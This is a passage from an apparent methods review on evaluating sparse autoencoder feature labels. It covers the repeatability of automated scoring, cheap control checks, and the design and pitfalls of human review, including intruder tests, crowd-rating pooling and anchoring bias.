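Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeat scores for the same feature. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when repeat scores for the same feature vary more than scores for different features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.5 as the minimum for a usable score and 0.75 as good.

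Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B. Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly fit the label.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
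| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest task overall, and fuzzing never reached 0.5. For each random draw, the researchers took ten of a feature's 100 most activating passages, then wrote and scored a new label. No task was reliable across these draws, although fuzzing did best. Results from a different source of text are harder to interpret, because a feature can genuinely respond more strongly to one kind of text, such as code.

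Similar labels can get different scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of switching between three types of SAE. They write that the random draw of passages explains 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M and that SAE architecture explains less than 7%, but their detailed results list 50% and 2%. In both cases, the choice of passages matters far more than the choice of SAE. The percentages appear to be shares of the variation caused by the five choices they tested, since they add up to about 100% without counting differences between features.

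### How far to trust the repeatability results

On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the scores had varied only because each feature happened to get easier or harder passages, the variation would have largely averaged out across features, and the averages would have differed by only a few hundredths. Apertus-8B had almost the same highs and lows in the same five draws, despite having different features. Purity followed a similar pattern. This suggests that something common to all features in a draw, such as the order of the items, affected the scores.

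The simulation prompt is also unusual because it calls for one number per text instead of one per token. For both reasons, the near-zero ICC may not apply to standard simulation.

The fuzzing result has a different problem, which is that average scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing, while the Neuronpedia runs averaged 0.84. If the scorer can hardly do the task, features will show few stable differences in score, and a low ICC is almost inevitable. The paper describes fuzzing as a test within activating passages, which resembles the early EleutherAI version that Llama 3 70B mostly failed. The result therefore doesn't show that every version of fuzzing is unreliable.

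Small samples probably contributed as well. The detection scores came from at most ten activating and ten non-activating passages. If the scorer applies a label correctly 80% of the time, scores from 20 items would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 from chance alone. With 200 items, as Paulo and colleagues used, it would be about 0.03.

Averaging several draws helps too, provided the differences between draws are random. The ICC of an average over $k$ draws is

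$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For detection, averaging five draws would be enough to raise Pythia's ICC from 0.18 to just over 0.5. Apertus would need 14 draws. If the ICC of a single draw is zero, averaging more draws will not raise it.

### Choosing the best features

Many researchers use scores to choose a few features for closer study, so it matters whether the same ones come out on top each time. Top-$k$ overlap compares the $k$ best-scoring features from two runs. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. With $N$ features in total, two random lists would have an overlap of about

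$$\frac{k}{2N-k}$$

Van der Ben and colleagues divide the observed overlap by this figure and recommend a result of at least 2, or twice chance. For the top ten features, they found the following averages across pairs of random draws:

| | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Twice chance is a very low threshold for short lists. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share a single feature reach 2.6 times chance, and identical lists would reach 49. At 6.2, the best result in the table, the two lists typically share only two or three features. Reporting the number of shared features is safer, as is choosing features by their average score over several runs.

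### Which controls to run, and in what order

It makes sense to start with the cheapest controls, because a fault in the items would invalidate all the later results. The costs below use the earlier estimate of $588 to score 100,000 features by detection with Llama 70B.

1. **Try explanation-free rules on the items.** Useful ones to try are the number of marks, whether the marks are next to each other, the position of each mark and the order of the passages. This needs no language model. Fuzzing rules should score about 0.5 and simulation rules about 0. If one does much better, rebuild the items with matched marks or random passage positions.
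2. **Shuffle the labels.** Score a few hundred features with each other's labels, using the same items and scorer. This costs about $3 for 500 features. A score well above chance means that a cue remains or that many of the labels are too vague to tell features apart. For simulation, also calculate the within-passage part of the score with the correct labels.
3. **Repeat the run with new passages.** Five draws for the same 500 features cost about $15, plus a small amount for writing the labels. Calculate the ICC and the top-$k$ overlap, and compare the average score from each draw. If the ICC is below 0.5, use more passages or average more draws. If the averages themselves differ widely, look for a fault in the procedure first.
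4. **Compare with a random baseline.** Train an SAE on a random version of the model, or freeze part of the SAE, then label and score its features in exactly the same way. This is the most expensive control, since each of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. It is unnecessary for showing that a label predicts when a feature is active, but important for any claim about what the model has learned.

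## Designing the human review

A reviewer can write a label, grade someone else's, mark the inputs that contain a concept, or pick out a passage that doesn't belong with the others. Some of these tasks test the feature and some test the label, so a rating is hard to interpret without a description of the task.

| Task | What the reviewer sees | What the answers measure | What they leave untested |
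|---|---|---|---|
| Write a label and mark the feature interpretable: yes, maybe or no | Activating examples | Whether the reviewer can find a pattern | The explainer's label |
| Rate a given label | The label and activating examples, usually the top ones | Whether the label fits those examples | Whether the label also fits inputs that don't activate the feature |
| Mark the inputs that contain the concept | The label and a mix of inputs, without their activations | How well the label predicts the activations | Whether a better label exists |
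| Find the intruder | Several activating examples and one non-activating one | Whether the activating examples have something recognisable in common | Any label |

Suppose people do all four tasks for the made-up measurement feature, which responds strongly to length, weight and volume but not to time or temperature. People who read the top activating examples would probably write the same label as the explainer, "units of measurement", and mark the feature as interpretable. They would also rate the explainer's label highly, since centimetres, grams and litres are all units. Given four such passages and "Rain fell on the empty street", they would easily find the intruder. Only marking inputs would reveal that the label is too broad. Reviewers would mark "The film lasts three hours" and "It was minus ten degrees outside" as containing units, and these marks would not match the feature's activations.

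Crowdsourced studies have usually had people rate how well a label fits the inputs that most strongly activate the feature. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall.

### Writing a label and rating the feature

Researchers often use yes, maybe and no ratings to compare types of SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard SAE with a gated one, which calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Five people rated 150 features of Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 features of Gemma 7B. For each feature, reviewers decided whether they could explain its behaviour, particularly on its top activating examples, wrote the explanation down and chose yes, maybe or no.

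Reviewers saw the features in random order and weren't told which type of SAE, layer or part of the model each one came from. Because of a debugging problem, however, they rated the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew where those came from.

Some reviewers are stricter than others, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. They counted no as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2. They then paired each gated feature with a standard one from the same place in the same model that the same person had rated, and subtracted the standard feature's score from the gated one's. The average difference was 0.13 in favour of gated SAEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). They conclude that gated features are at least comparable to standard ones but not definitely more interpretable. Nearly all of the advantage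 came from SAEs trained on the models' feed-forward layers, where the difference averaged 0.40. In the other two places, it averaged 0.05 and −0.07.

A follow-up study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), used nearly the same design to test JumpReLU SAEs, which set every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Five people each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, giving 405 ratings. Ratings were similar for JumpReLU SAEs, gated SAEs, and SAEs that keep only the largest activations (TopK). With only 135 ratings per type, the study rules out a large difference between the types but not a modest one, since a gap of ten percentage points in the share of yes answers could easily be due to chance.

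The question also changed between the two studies. In the follow-up, reviewers saw examples from the whole activation range and judged whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. A feature that is clear in its top examples but noisy at lower activations could get a "yes" in the gated study and a "no" in the follow-up, so the shares of interpretable features in the two studies aren't comparable.

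In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a scale from 0 to 100 instead. People rated neurons and SAE features of Pythia-70M, some chosen at random and others for having the largest effect on a particular task.

| How Marks and colleagues chose them | Neurons, average rating | SAE features, average rating |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 with the largest effect on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
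| 30 with the largest effect on identifying professions from biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The gap between neurons and SAE features is large in every row, but it is less clear how far it would hold with other reviewers. Marks and colleagues don't say how many reviewers there were in their account of the ratings. They recruited the reviewers from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and expect a random sample of people to vary more.

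For these ratings, reviewers saw both the examples that activated the feature and the words whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed it. A high rating could therefore mean that the inputs had a clear pattern, that the effect on the output was clear, or both.

### Finding the intruder

In the intruder test, Paulo and Belrose replace the question "is this feature interpretable?" with a task that has a right answer. They adapted it from a 2009 test of topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. Each item takes four steps:

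1. Choose a tenth of the feature's activation range and draw four passages of 32 tokens from it, with the active tokens highlighted.
2. Draw an intruder, which is a passage that activates other features but not this one.
3. Highlight random tokens in the intruder, using the average number of highlights in the activating passages, rounded down.
4. Show the reviewer all five passages and record whether they pick the intruder.

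A feature's score is the share of correct answers over many items. Guessing gives 20%.

Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, using features from four SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They usually saw 10 to 20 items per feature. They mixed the features at random because a person who sees several items in a row about one feature can learn its pattern from the earlier ones. They also hid which part of the activation range the passages came from.

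In the final version of the study, published at ICLR 2026, people found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features. An earlier version reported 65% on 56 features. Accuracy was 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of the activation range, and lower but still well above chance for weak activations. Accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and below 30%, close to chance, for one in seven.

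These averages are more reliable than the scores for single features. If a reviewer's true accuracy on a feature is 64%, a score based on 15 items has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A feature that scores 55% may therefore be no harder than one that scores 70%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task on the same features, with 50 items per feature. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, so the two largely agreed on which features were interpretable. People were usually more accurate than Claude. Paulo and Belrose find the human advantage reassuring because it suggests that the model wasn't using convoluted patterns that people can't see.

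Two human judges also scored 40 features. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had a correlation of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. The gap between 0.86 and 0.69 is weak evidence of a real difference, because each judge saw only three to five items per feature and a single answer could change a score by 20 to 33 percentage points. Both judges knew the method well, so other reviewers might agree less.

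Because the test uses no label, a high score shows only that a person can see something the four activating passages share and the intruder lacks. That shared trait may not be what activates the feature. If all four passages about measurements came from recipes, a reviewer could find the intruder by looking for the passage that isn't about cooking. Highlighting could also reveal the intruder, because active tokens are sometimes next to each other, while the randomly highlighted tokens in an intruder usually aren't. The test would be stricter if intruders resembled the activating passages and had highlights in a similar arrangement.

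When a label scores badly, the intruder test can help show whether the problem is the label or the feature. If reviewers can reliably find the intruder, the problem is more likely to be the label.

### Choosing which inputs to show

The most direct way to test a label is to have people mark which inputs contain the concept, but this is expensive when the concept is rare. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper way to do this, using labels for neurons in two image models. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed a label and 15 images, and the worker selected the images that contained the concept. The researchers scored each label by the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations.

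Each task cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image. Having three people mark all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost $600 per label. Having them mark a random sample of 180 images would cost $2.16, but if the concept were in 0.1% of images, the sample would have an 84% chance of containing no examples of it.

Oikarinen and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which selects informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation. Ideally, the probability of choosing image $x$ would be

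$$q^*(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar c(x)$ is 1 or 0 for whether the concept is present, each after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Nobody knows $c$ before the study, so they estimate it with SigLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They then mix the result with uniform sampling:

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

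Here $p(x)$ is 1/50,000, the probability of drawing the image at random. The uniform part gives every image a chance of selection, even if SigLIP wrongly rates it as irrelevant.

Each selected image gets a weight of $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is its chance of selection on each draw under random sampling and $q(x)$ is its chance under the sampling method actually used. If these are 1/50,000 and 1/500, the image is 100 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample, so it counts for a hundredth as much. The weights prevent the review from overestimating how common the concept is.

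The method needs about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling for the same accuracy, although the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that, with 180 images, importance sampling reduced the average error in the estimated correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. The error stayed at 27% for concepts that SigLIP recognises little better than chance. Choosing images by activation alone, without any such model, still did much better than uniform sampling. For text features, a language model could replace SigLIP.

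### Pooling noisy ratings

When a concept is rare, even a small error rate among crowd workers makes most of their positive marks wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain the concept, and workers are wrong 13% of the time. One worker would correctly mark 87 images and wrongly mark 1,287. A majority vote of three workers would give 95 correct marks and 458 wrong ones.

Bayesian pooling takes the rarity of the concept into account. Let $\pi$ be the share of images that contain the concept and $\eta$ the error rate. If $a$ out of $m$ workers say yes, the probability that the concept is present is

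$$P = \frac{(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a}\,\pi}{(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a}\,\pi + \eta^a\,(1-\eta)^{m-a}\,(1-\pi)}$$

The first term in the denominator is the probability that the concept is present and the workers gave these answers. The second is the probability that it is absent and they gave the same answers.

With $\eta = 0.13$ and $\pi = 0.01$, two yes ratings out of two give

$$P = \frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.00757}{0.00757 + 0.01673} = 0.31$$

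Even when both workers say yes, the concept is probably absent. A third yes raises the probability to 0.75.

Those two values come from the preprint. The final version estimates an error rate of 23% and sets $\pi$ to 5%. The table shows what three ratings would mean in each case.

| Yes ratings out of three | Majority vote | Pooled, 13% errors and 1% prior | Pooled, 23% errors and 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
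| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

The biggest difference is in the row with two yes ratings, which majority voting treats as certain. Each yes multiplies the odds by $(1-\eta)/\eta$ and each no divides them by the same factor, so a yes and a no cancel. Two yes ratings and one no therefore count the same as a single yes.

The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently. If an image is ambiguous, three people may all make the same mistake, and 0.75 would be too high. Oikarinen and colleagues tried letting the error rate differ between images, but the results were slightly worse. Varying $\pi$ between 0.02 and 0.2 made little difference to the correlation.

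A more powerful version replaces the fixed $\pi$ with SigLIP's estimate for each image. With a 23% error rate, two yes ratings and one no give a probability of 0.77 if SigLIP's estimate is 0.5, but only 0.003 if its estimate is 0.001. This version is more accurate when there are few ratings, but the result is no longer a purely human judgement. Anyone comparing human ratings with automated scores should use the fixed prior, because otherwise both would depend on a model's output.

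### What the crowdsourcing study saved and found

Pooling reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Combined with importance sampling, it reduced the total cost by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for 1,000 labels. The preprint reported larger savings, a factor of 150 and a final cost of $720. Its validation study found a lower error rate among workers but covered only five neurons, compared with ten in the final version.

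The 1,000 labels came from five labelling methods, each applied to 100 neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Three people rated each of 180 images per label. The table gives the average correlation between the pooled ratings and the activations.

| Method | How it chooses a label | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, fixed prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
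|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole activation range | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches activations to concepts using an image–text model | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | Picks the image category that best separates high from low activations | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the top activating images | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
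| MAIA | Has a GPT-4o agent run experiments on the neuron | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in all four columns, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than it looks in the SigLIP columns. The version tested uses a SigLIP model to choose its labels, so a SigLIP prior could favour it. With the fixed prior, it was still significantly better than the other three methods, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect could have been due to chance in both models.

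The two methods that use language models did no better than the simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because these methods focus on highly activating images, which makes their labels too specific, and because the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron. They acknowledge that the result may not apply to SAE features, which might suit language-model labels better.

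All the correlations are low, probably in part because some neurons respond to several concepts, such as one in ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. But a few ViT-B-16 neurons had labels that scored above 0.5, including a neuron that seemed to activate only on ibexes and mountain goats.

### Choosing the sample, reviewers and instructions

Only a random sample of features supports a claim about the whole SAE. If Marks and colleagues had reported only the features that matter for identifying professions, the average rating would have been 81.5 instead of 52.8. But a small random sample may contain few features with very high or very low automated scores. To check those scores, reviewers can instead sample equally from each score range, as long as any overall average weights each range by the number of features it contains.

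Reviewers can judge top-activating examples quickly, but examples from the whole activation range test the label on everything most readers will assume it covers. Reporting results separately for each part of the range, as Paulo and Belrose do, avoids having to choose between the two. As with automated scoring, the examples should be different from those the explainer used.

With a budget of 600 ratings, a team could review 600 features once or 200 features three times. Reviewing each feature once gives a more precise estimate of the average. If 60% of features would get a "yes", the standard error would be 2 percentage points with 600 features and at least 3.5 with 200. But when each feature has one reviewer, as in the gated SAE study, a "no" could come from an unclear feature or a strict reviewer. A good compromise is to give most features one reviewer and have every reviewer rate a shared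 subset, as Paulo and Belrose did with 40 features.

When people mark inputs, extra reviewers also correct errors. In their validation study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the best balance between reviewers and images depends on the budget, and that with little money it is better to show more images to fewer people. For about $2.20 per label, they chose three people and 180 images, and expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 25% with the fixed prior. With fewer than 100 ratings per label, SigLIP alone was at least as accurate as any method that used human ratings. Purely human ratings were best only above 1,000 per label. These thresholds probably favour the model, because the test used clear ImageNet categories, most of which SigLIP recognises well.

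Crowd workers are cheap and have no stake in the result, but they make more mistakes. The 23% error rate was for workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. When three of the study's researchers rated some of the same material, they agreed with one another much more than the workers did (0.77 compared with 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Crowd workers may also favour simple labels over ones that need specialist knowledge. For a feature about programming errors or tax law, a few experts will probably be more useful than many crowd workers. Researchers who rate their own features need stricter blinding, because they may want a particular result.

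Reviewers comparing SAEs shouldn't know which one a feature came from, and reviewers checking automated scores shouldn't see the scores. Reviewers who write their own labels should do so before reading the explainer's, which could influence them. Hiding this information takes little more than a shuffled list and an interface that leaves out a few fields. Swapping some labels between features also helps, because it shows whether reviewers accept any label that sounds plausible.

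**What to tell reviewers.** Instructions should specify which activations count, whether a feature with two clear meanings is a "yes" or a "maybe", and whether to judge inputs, outputs or both. Marks and colleagues noticed that their reviewers often described topics, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as plural nouns. They suggest testing other instructions. Adding an example of each kind of pattern would be an easy first change to test.

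Reviewers also need a way to reject a label that can't be applied. MAIA sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which reviewers can't match to any image. A scale from 0 to 100 records finer differences than yes, maybe and no, but one person's 60 may be another's 80, so it works best when the same people rate everything being compared. For marking inputs, a simple yes or no is enough, and a few items with known answers can be used to estimate the error rate for the pooling formula.

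## How human reviewers go wrong

A reviewer can follow good instructions carefully and still approve a false label, because a handful of examples can share a property that the feature doesn't respond to in general. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documented this in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, two years before researchers began labelling SAE features in large numbers.

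### A clear pattern that changes with the text

In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two people read sets of sentences and looked for a pattern in each set. Some sets were the sentences that most activated a single neuron, some were those that most activated a random direction in BERT's activations, and some were random sentences. The researchers collected the most activating sentences separately from each of four text collections.

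| Source of the sentences | Number tested | How often people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The pattern people found for a neuron often changed with the text they read. Across the four collections, they found about 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Someone who read sentences from only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

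Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, BERT's activations place similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be near each other and have something in common. Second, each collection covers only a small part of possible English, so the furthest sentences in one collection can be quite different from those in another. As a hypothetical example, they could be football results in a collection of news and quarrels between siblings in a collection of novels. Third, people sometimes make mistakes, and some of the annotators found patterns more readily than others.

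Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a unit is special. But people found patterns in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so the patterns they saw for neurons and directions were mostly real. It would still be a mistake to assume that a neuron responds to its pattern everywhere.

Studies of SAE features have since found similar failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes, small classifiers that use feature activations to detect a property of a text. Many did badly on text that differed from their training data. Removing the features whose labels looked irrelevant helped only a little, which suggested that the relevant features were also unreliable on new text, and at least one of them was. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features of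 Gemma 2 that track whether a question can be answered, and found that they transferred inconsistently between datasets. Probes trained directly on the model's activations were also erratic, so the SAE is probably not the only cause.

Some features do carry over to new data. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an SAE on images of prostate tissue and named 69 of its 2,048 features after patterns that pathologists recognise. Without retraining, the features for one of these patterns, cribriform glands, detected it in biopsies from another hospital with an AUROC of 0.849. This is weaker evidence about ordinary labels, because the researchers had adjusted the SAE to match pathologists' annotations instead of inferring each feature's meaning from its top examples.

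The obvious remedy is to draw examples from at least two kinds of text. If reviewers who see different collections write different labels, the feature should have a broader label, several labels, or no label.

### Patterns that aren't there

The 14% rate for random sentences comes from only 29 sets, so it is approximate, but it shows why false patterns matter more for some SAEs than others. Suppose reviewers find a pattern in 14% of meaningless features and never miss a real one. If the true share of interpretable features is $p$, the share they report will be

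$$p + 0.14(1-p)$$

If reviewers called 80% of features interpretable, the true share would then be about 77%, a small error. If they called 20% interpretable, the true share would be only 7%, so most of the features they called interpretable would be false alarms. Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate for their own reviewers and task by mixing some sets of random passages into the review.

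Reviewers can also try to prove a promising label wrong. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a feature that is active when a word appears that was followed by "board" earlier in the text. In "blackboard: shared black", for example, it is active on the second "black". They considered two simpler explanations:

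- The feature might respond to any repeated sequence. They gave the model random repeated tokens, and the feature was active only where the repetition pointed to "board".
- The feature might be active whenever the model expects "board". They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board", and the feature stayed inactive. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, it became active.

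Neither explanation could have been ruled out by reading more top examples, since all three descriptions fit them.

### Accepting the label on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which for a reviewer is often the explainer's label. In a small example from Kim and colleagues, a researcher read the labels first and later reversed three judgements. Larger experiments on anchoring have used other kinds of annotation.

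Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as "vaccine hesitancy". Five people tagged each quotation. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, and others saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested. The table gives the share of GPT-4's tags that people also chose.

| People who had to choose the tag | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
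|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions, including one that disclosed they came from AI. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. They also changed the findings. The tag for basing decisions on data applied to 4 quotations when people worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions as text.

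The higher agreement does not show that the labels are better. Schroeder and colleagues graded the same GPT-4 answers against people who had worked alone and people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The average F1 score was 0.47 against the first group and 0.79 against the second. An explainer's labels could also score higher, without being any better, if reviewers read them first.

How much people miss depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, then asked 2,784 people to check them. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A label that is slightly too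 broad is more like this last kind of error, because "units of measurement" looks right next to centimetres and grams.

People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Bonus payments made no clear difference, and neither did starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three right ones. Having to supply the correct figure made people less likely to reject a suggestion, right or wrong, and overall accuracy was about the same (68% with the requirement, 66% without). Reviewers who must write a better label each time they reject one will probably reject fewer, so it seems better to record the verdict first and ask for a replacement later.

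Neither experiment used feature labels, so the effect could be larger or smaller with them. One small study, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), found much less anchoring. Two people judged the emotions in 40 Polish texts with a model's answers in view. When the researchers hid the answers in a second experiment, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the answers, but two annotators are too few to show that anchoring is harmless.

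There are at least two ways to limit how much a model's suggestion sways reviewers. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators record their own judgement before they see the model's. They still benefit from the model, which in several cases found examples they had overlooked. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes showing people two conflicting model outputs, so there is no single suggestion to accept. For features, a reviewer could choose between labels from two explainers or answer "neither".

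### Authors who rate their own features

Researchers often review the features of their own SAEs. Kissane and colleagues are a typical example, though they disclose it more openly than most. Two of them inspected 30 random features from each SAE and decided whether each had a clear explanation. They set a fairly high bar, for example requiring a pattern to hold in all 20 top examples and in random weaker ones. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, they judged between 60% and 97% of the features interpretable.

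Those percentages would be hard to interpret even if both raters were fair. The raters inspected the features together, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed. The review also had no comparison group, so any leniency directly biases the result. In a blind comparison of two SAEs, a lenient reviewer is lenient to both, so the measured difference between them may still be accurate.

Authors may still be the best available reviewers, since they know the method and are willing to spend time on it. They can rate features separately before discussing them, with neurons or random directions mixed in, without knowing which are which. Someone outside the project can rate a subset. Publishing the reviewed features, as Kissane and colleagues did for GPT-2 small, lets anyone who doubts a verdict look at the same examples.

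### Mixed features that look clean, and abstract ones that look like noise

Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions. They may have been overconfident about some features that have several meanings, and they may have missed patterns too abstract to spot in their examples.

The "board" feature shows how easily a reviewer could make the second error. Someone who read only the highlighted words might see "black", "chalk" and "skate", which seem unrelated, and call the feature noise. The connection is that "board" followed each of these words earlier in the passage. Kissane and colleagues' interface therefore also marked the earlier words that contributed most to the activation. Longer passages also help because they include more of this earlier text.

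Reviewers can also make the opposite error and accept a label that is too broad, even after carefully reading many examples. Kim and colleagues point out that features affected by absorption, such as the mathematics feature that stays inactive on algebra, seem to have one meaning when viewed in isolation. Reviewing features one at a time therefore won't reveal where they fail to activate. Reviewers need to see text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, preferably with the neighbouring feature that is active instead.

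People also write labels that are right but too coarse. The 722 human-labelled features that McCann analysed shared only 235 different labels. Anyone who copies those labels without the notes loses qualifications such as "except". A separate field for exceptions, published with the label, would preserve these with almost no extra work.

### When reviewers need to be specialists

Almost anyone can judge the label for a feature that responds to dogs. Most people would struggle with a protein model's feature for a binding site, because the site looks to them like an arbitrary string of letters. Someone who doesn't program would have just as much trouble with a feature for a particular kind of memory error in code.

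Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer simple labels. That preference would bias a comparison between explainers, because an explainer that wrote "medical text" could score higher than one that correctly wrote "drugs that slow the heart". Pooling several ratings can correct for careless mistakes, such as those behind the 13% error rate in Oikarinen and colleagues' first test, but not for knowledge that all the workers lack.

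In one table in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the suggested figure was correct, but people could recognise this only if they knew two different ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Just 21% of the answers were right, far below the 50% expected from guessing between correct and incorrect. Asking more people with similar knowledge would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

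Specialists can do well. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the numerical representations that a search system uses for medical texts. Five medical experts read feature labels and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given text. Their predictions correlated with the activations at 0.81 and were right on 27 of 30 items. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 73% to 98%. The features also came from the 60 with the best scores, so the result shows that experts can use good labels, not that a typical label is good. The figures combine the five experts' answers, so they don't show how much the experts agreed.

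Agreement among experts should be reported separately, because it can be low even when every expert is competent. Pathologists often disagree about tissue near the boundary between two cancer grades, and about whether glands are cribriform. Zafeiriou and colleagues kept this disagreement in their data. Three pathologists outlined nine patterns on each tissue sample, and the researchers trained the SAE to predict what fraction of the three had marked each spot. They left out three of the patterns because two or more pathologists had marked the same tissue too rarely. On a separate set of biopsies, the system's grades agreed with three pathologists' grades almost as closely as the pathologists agreed with one another, which is about the best result that could be expected.

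The three researchers in *Beyond Top Activations* agreed with one another far more than crowd workers did, but they were experts in the method, not in a difficult subject such as medicine or law. A review in those fields should have at least two specialists independently rate some of the same features and let them answer "I can't judge this".

### What 30 features say about 16,000

Even perfect reviewers can't say much about a large SAE after looking at a few dozen features. Kissane and colleagues make this explicit with Clopper–Pearson intervals. If reviewers call $x$ out of $n$ random features interpretable, the 95% interval contains every true share $p$ for which

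$$P(X \le x) > 0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge x) > 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of interpretable features in a random sample of $n$. In other words, it leaves out the shares that would make the observed count surprisingly low or surprisingly high. The table shows what a result of 80% would mean for an SAE with 16,384 features.

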